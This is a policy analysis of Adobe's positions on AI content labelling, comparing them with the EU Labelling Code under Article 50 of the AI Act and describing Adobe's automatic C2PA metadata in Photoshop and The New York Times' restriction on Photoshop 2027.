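Adobe would gain from much of what it asks for. It already marks pictures that Firefly generates from scratch, so a law requiring this would mean little extra work for Adobe, while a competitor without a marking system would have to build or adopt one. The duty to preserve credentials would fall mostly on other companies' platforms. Adobe also has unusual influence over the standard. It says in the March 2026 report that it chairs C2PA's technical working group, co-chairs the conformance task force, and employs a full-time provenance team that includes people who work on advocacy.

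The case is weaker on copyright. Adobe warns business customers that using pictures from models trained on protected works can lead to "expensive lawsuits", so a law that required permission for all training would strengthen its sales pitch. Yet Adobe hasn't publicly asked for such a law, and has instead asked for opt-outs and broad access to data. If courts accepted that training is fair use, Firefly's licensed data would lose some of its appeal. But Adobe also has reasons to want access. Rao said the narrower dataset had required extra engineering and testing, and that government support mattered most where large licensed collections were hard to find.

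Anyone can implement the C2PA standard, so Adobe can't simply shut a rival out. The software tools are free, and many of Adobe's competitors have joined C2PA. But an open standard can still suit the companies that do most of the work on it, and openness doesn't settle who decides how the standard develops. Complying also costs money even though the tools are free, because a company has to build them into its products, obtain a certificate from an approved authority and meet C2PA's security requirements. Adobe began to do all of this early. A free app for artists may also bring customers to Adobe's paid software.

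Support from Adobe's competitors is the best evidence that C2PA is more than an Adobe project. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members, and in 2025 Samsung and Google released phones that support Content Credentials. Another organisation seems to have recommended the standard to the EU as well. *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby register, cites Content Credentials as a solution that meets sensible criteria for images, audio and video. Adobe's entry in the register doesn't include the paper, and its long passages on video games and coding assistants suggest that a different company wrote it.

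But large companies could all benefit from a standard that is harder for others to use. The same author warns that open-source AI systems have a security problem because anyone can change their code. A hacker could make the program send one picture for signing and attach the resulting credential to another. Competitors that support the standard also don't have to follow the training preference. They can read Content Credentials to label AI images and still ignore an artist's request in the same record.

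## Did the final EU rules match Adobe's requests, and how has Adobe applied them?

The EU's Labelling Code, the voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, calls for signed metadata of the kind Adobe has promoted for years. But it does not name C2PA or stop social networks from stripping the metadata. Its rule on edited pictures is stricter than the one Adobe proposed to American legislators. Adobe has not signed the Code, but since August 2026 its apps have automatically attached C2PA metadata to AI output. In November The New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid the newest version of Photoshop because of such labels.

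### How the Code took shape

The European Commission consulted the public on Article 50 in 2025. Independent experts then wrote the Code in two groups, one for providers of generative AI and one for deployers. The first draft came out in December 2025, the second in March 2026 and the final text on 10 June 2026.

Google objected to the second draft. The human rights group WITNESS replied in support of layered marking (putting more than one type of mark on the same content) and cited an Adobe product as proof that it works. The example shows that a company can combine the techniques in a working product, but it is weaker evidence of what this would cost a small provider or whether Adobe does it in all its apps.

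In the final text, "will" introduces measures that signatories must follow, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones, as Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explain in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Some of what Adobe wanted is only encouraged.

Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law, so a regulator could in principle still find a signatory in breach. The European Commission nevertheless promotes the Code as a "legally certain" route to compliance.

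### Two marks for most content

For images, audio, video and document files, signatories must use at least two layers of marking. The first is metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and a time-stamp so that tampering can be detected. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Document files include PDFs and Word documents, so the rule matters for Adobe's Acrobat as well as Firefly.

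Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark anything longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Bontcheva and colleagues accept that the watermark may be less reliable near that length than in a long document.

An image generator that follows the Code would give the harbour picture both a signed record and a watermark. If a social network then removes the record, a detector should still find the watermark. Together, the two marks must withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Metadata survives few of these changes, so detection mostly depends on the watermark.

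Unlike the watermark in C2PA's scheme, the Code's watermark does not have to link back to the lost record. A signal that only identifies the picture as one company's AI output seems to be enough. A provider could therefore comply with the Code even if the picture loses its editing history the first time someone uploads it. Fingerprinting, the third technique in Adobe's description of Content Credentials, is optional under the Code and not sufficient on its own.

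The Code tells signatories to adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, without saying which. The press standards body IPTC says only C2PA fits the description. Companies that sign therefore have a strong reason to use C2PA for now, though another standard could qualify later.

A provider may also use a different technique, even a single one, if it can show regulators that the result is at least as good. No recognised benchmarks for this exist yet, so the provider would have to document its own tests and let regulators review them. Otherwise, apart from free-form text, the Code accepts a single layer only for AI built into a physical product whose output cannot leave the product. This exception is much narrower than the one for lower-risk output that Adobe's trade associations BSA and ITI wanted.

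### Keeping the marks and reading them

Signatories to the Code must make their best efforts to keep metadata marks that are already in a file. For example, if a designer uploads a marked picture to another company's AI editor and asks it to add a boat, the editor should preserve the mark if it follows an open standard that the editor can recognise. The Code allows changes needed to keep the metadata accurate, and exempts purposes such as security research.

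Signatories must also state in their terms of use or documentation that deliberately removing marks is prohibited, although open-source providers need only alert users to this as good practice. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools meant to get around the marks.

Detection has to be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. For metadata, an open standard lets anyone build a reader. Watermarks are harder, because someone with an unfamiliar picture may not know which company's detector to try. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to solve this, and they can choose among several methods:

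- a standard way for one program to query many companies' detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector
- a shared detector that any other signatory can join
- another solution that works about as well

Until then, a watermark may survive on a picture that nobody knows how to check.

### Comparing the Code with Adobe's requests

Adobe has published few detailed requests to the EU, so much of this comparison relies on what it told American lawmakers. Even where the Code matches Adobe's position, Adobe may not have asked the EU for the same thing.

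| Subject | Adobe's public position | Labelling Code |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Companies should adopt C2PA, and standards bodies should make it the leading standard | Signatories must use signed metadata and follow established standards |
| Watermarks | Adobe promotes them as part of Content Credentials but has not publicly asked for a legal duty | Signatories must add them to most content |
| Edited content | AI toolmakers should mark it or give users a tool to do so | Signatories must mark it unless Article 50 exempts the edit |
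| User choice | Creators should decide whether to include personal details | Signatories should leave out sensitive details unless strictly necessary or a user asks for them |
| Platforms | Lawmakers should require platforms to preserve provenance data and let users see it | Signatories that run platforms are encouraged to preserve metadata marks |

The final rules match Adobe's requests most closely on metadata. Adobe wanted other companies and standards bodies to choose C2PA and did not publicly ask the EU to make it compulsory. The Code lets companies choose, but currently gives them few alternatives to C2PA. It also fits Adobe's approach to personal details, in which the AI mark is automatic and the creator's name is optional. The Code recommends keeping personal details in a separate part of the metadata.

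The EU rules differ from Adobe's American proposal on edited content. Under the proposal, if a designer added a boat to a picture, the toolmaker could have let the designer decide whether to mark it. In the EU, the provider must mark an insertion that changes the picture's meaning, whatever the designer prefers.

Adobe got the least of what it wanted from the rules on platforms. Rao wanted the US Congress to make platforms preserve and display provenance metadata, whereas the Labelling Code only encourages signatories to preserve it. Google and Meta, which run very large platforms, have signed, but they could ignore this encouragement without breaking the Code.

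Adobe also proposed that camera and phone makers let people attach provenance data when they take a picture. The provider rules in the Code have no equivalent because Article 50(2) deals with AI output. The rules therefore don't directly help photographers prove that a picture came from a camera.

### Adobe's missing signature

Adobe is not on the European Commission's list of 266 signatories. Of those organisations, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. About 190 had signed by the end of July, and the other 76 or so joined later. The providers include Getty Images, whose picture library competes with Adobe Stock, and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs.

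Adobe is not the only C2PA member that did not sign. Of the six organisations that launched C2PA, only Microsoft is on the list of signatories, and Amazon, another member, is also missing. Some of the others may have had less reason to sign. For example, the chip designer Arm may not supply a generative AI system that needs marking.

Neither Adobe nor the Commission appears to have explained Adobe's absence from the list of signatories, and the list alone is not evidence of a motive. Adobe must comply with Article 50 whether or not it signs the Code. It can follow every measure in the Code without signing, or use other methods, but it has to show regulators that its marking meets the law's four tests. Signing does make a practical difference, because the Commission invited signatories to join two task forces, on good practice and on improving the technology. Adobe already works on both subjects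 through C2PA.

### Automatic marks in Adobe's apps

Adobe began adding C2PA metadata across its apps in August 2026, according to a Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). In its *Generative AI content labeling FAQ*, Adobe says the apps attach the metadata whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative AI tool to create or modify content. Users cannot turn this off. Adobe attributes the change to new transparency laws, including the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act.

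This goes further than Adobe's own proposal for edited content. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) explains that a separate Content Credentials setting in Photoshop records a fuller editing history only if the user enables it. But a photographer who leaves that setting off can still get an AI mark.

The automatic record may include the app, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole file or modified it. Most of these details are optional under the Labelling Code. Adobe does not add a visible label, but it offers tools for people who want to add one. This is consistent with Article 50, which leaves visible labels to deployers. Social networks and other sites decide whether to show their users a label based on the metadata.

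It is unclear whether Adobe also adds a watermark automatically. The FAQ describes only metadata. Adobe calls the credentials from its free app for artists "screenshot-proof", so it evidently has some way to preserve a record when the metadata is lost, but Photoshop and Firefly might not use it on every AI image.

In *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, Brinsa (2026) describes a small test of using Photoshop's Generative Fill tool and exporting the result in several formats. The JPEG, PNG and WebP files all carried the AI record, even with both credential settings on "None". The BMP file did not, because that format has no place for the record. A watermark would remain in the BMP because it is part of the picture itself, but a metadata check would not detect it. If Adobe adds no watermark, the BMP leaves Photoshop unmarked, and Adobe would need another way to show that its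 marking is robust.

### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

On 24 November 2026 The Verge reported that The New York Times had told freelance photographers by email not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later updates) on its assignments. In the email, which Slashdot quotes, the Times warned that the new AI features work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could add a label to the file marking a real photograph as AI output. Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the restriction.

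Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when it published its report, and does not appear to have replied publicly since. The Times did not name a particular feature. Brinsa notes that nobody has identified a Times photograph with a wrong label, so the restriction seems to be a precaution.

The Times was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, alongside Adobe and Twitter, and in 2021 it built a prototype provenance system that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. But it is concerned that readers could mistake a photograph of a real event for a fabricated one. The paper says it does not digitally manipulate news photographs, apart from minimal colour adjustments.

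A photographer could use generative AI without meaning to. Since October 2024, Photoshop's Remove tool, which erases unwanted objects, has had an "Auto" mode that determines, area by area, whether to use generative AI. Brinsa offers this as an example of the problem but does not claim it prompted the email. Photoshop warns users about the AI record, but in Brinsa's test the warning appeared only at export, after the edit.

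Older features such as automated selection should not trigger a mark if Adobe's FAQ is accurate, because the FAQ excludes traditional AI features and selecting part of a picture does not generate anything. The Verge also suggested, however, that such features may now count as AI. The FAQ does not list the "qualifying" tools, so a photographer cannot use it to check a tool before opening a picture.

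Avoiding the new version doesn't remove the risk either. Photoshop 2026 may also write AI labels, since Adobe began the rollout before the 2027 release. Lightroom, Adobe's other main photo editor, also writes them. One user complained that the label remained after an edit with Generative Remove, even though Content Credentials were off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was intentional and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small retouches. The Times's rule is less precise than a ban on generative tools, but it is easier to follow because a photographer can check a version number in seconds.

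### When does a light edit need a mark?

Whether EU law requires an AI mark on an edited picture depends on what the edit changes, while Adobe's description of its system starts with the tool used. For example, the Commission exempts filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio. If a photographer does this with a generative tool that Adobe treats as qualifying, the file gets an AI mark that Article 50 does not seem to require.

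Adobe would have understandable reasons for marking too much. Software can easily record that someone used a generative tool, but it can't easily determine whether removing a figure from the edge of a photograph changed the meaning of the scene. Providers could also be fined for leaving out a required mark, while adding an unnecessary one mostly causes trouble for the user. The Times case is not clear evidence of a fault in Article 50, because California's law may also require marks that the EU's does not.

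Some new features are close to the limit of the exemption. Version 28.0 includes Relight, which lets users add up to three light sources to a picture and adjust their position and colour (Adobe, 2026). They could presumably use it for both the small colour corrections that are exempt and the extreme lightening that is not.

Much of the harm depends on how platforms handle a file after it leaves Photoshop. In 2024 Meta relied on signals in files to label pictures, and it put "Made with AI" on some photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures it detected as edited, but kept it visible on fully generated ones. Adobe's metadata can distinguish edited pictures from generated ones, but a platform may ignore the distinction.

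More detailed records might help picture editors tell a removed dust spot from a removed person. The Labelling Code encourages providers to record the type of edit, such as "object removal", and allows detectors to show which part of a picture AI changed. Both measures are optional, and Adobe's FAQ mentions neither. Readers would see these details only if the platform chose to show them.
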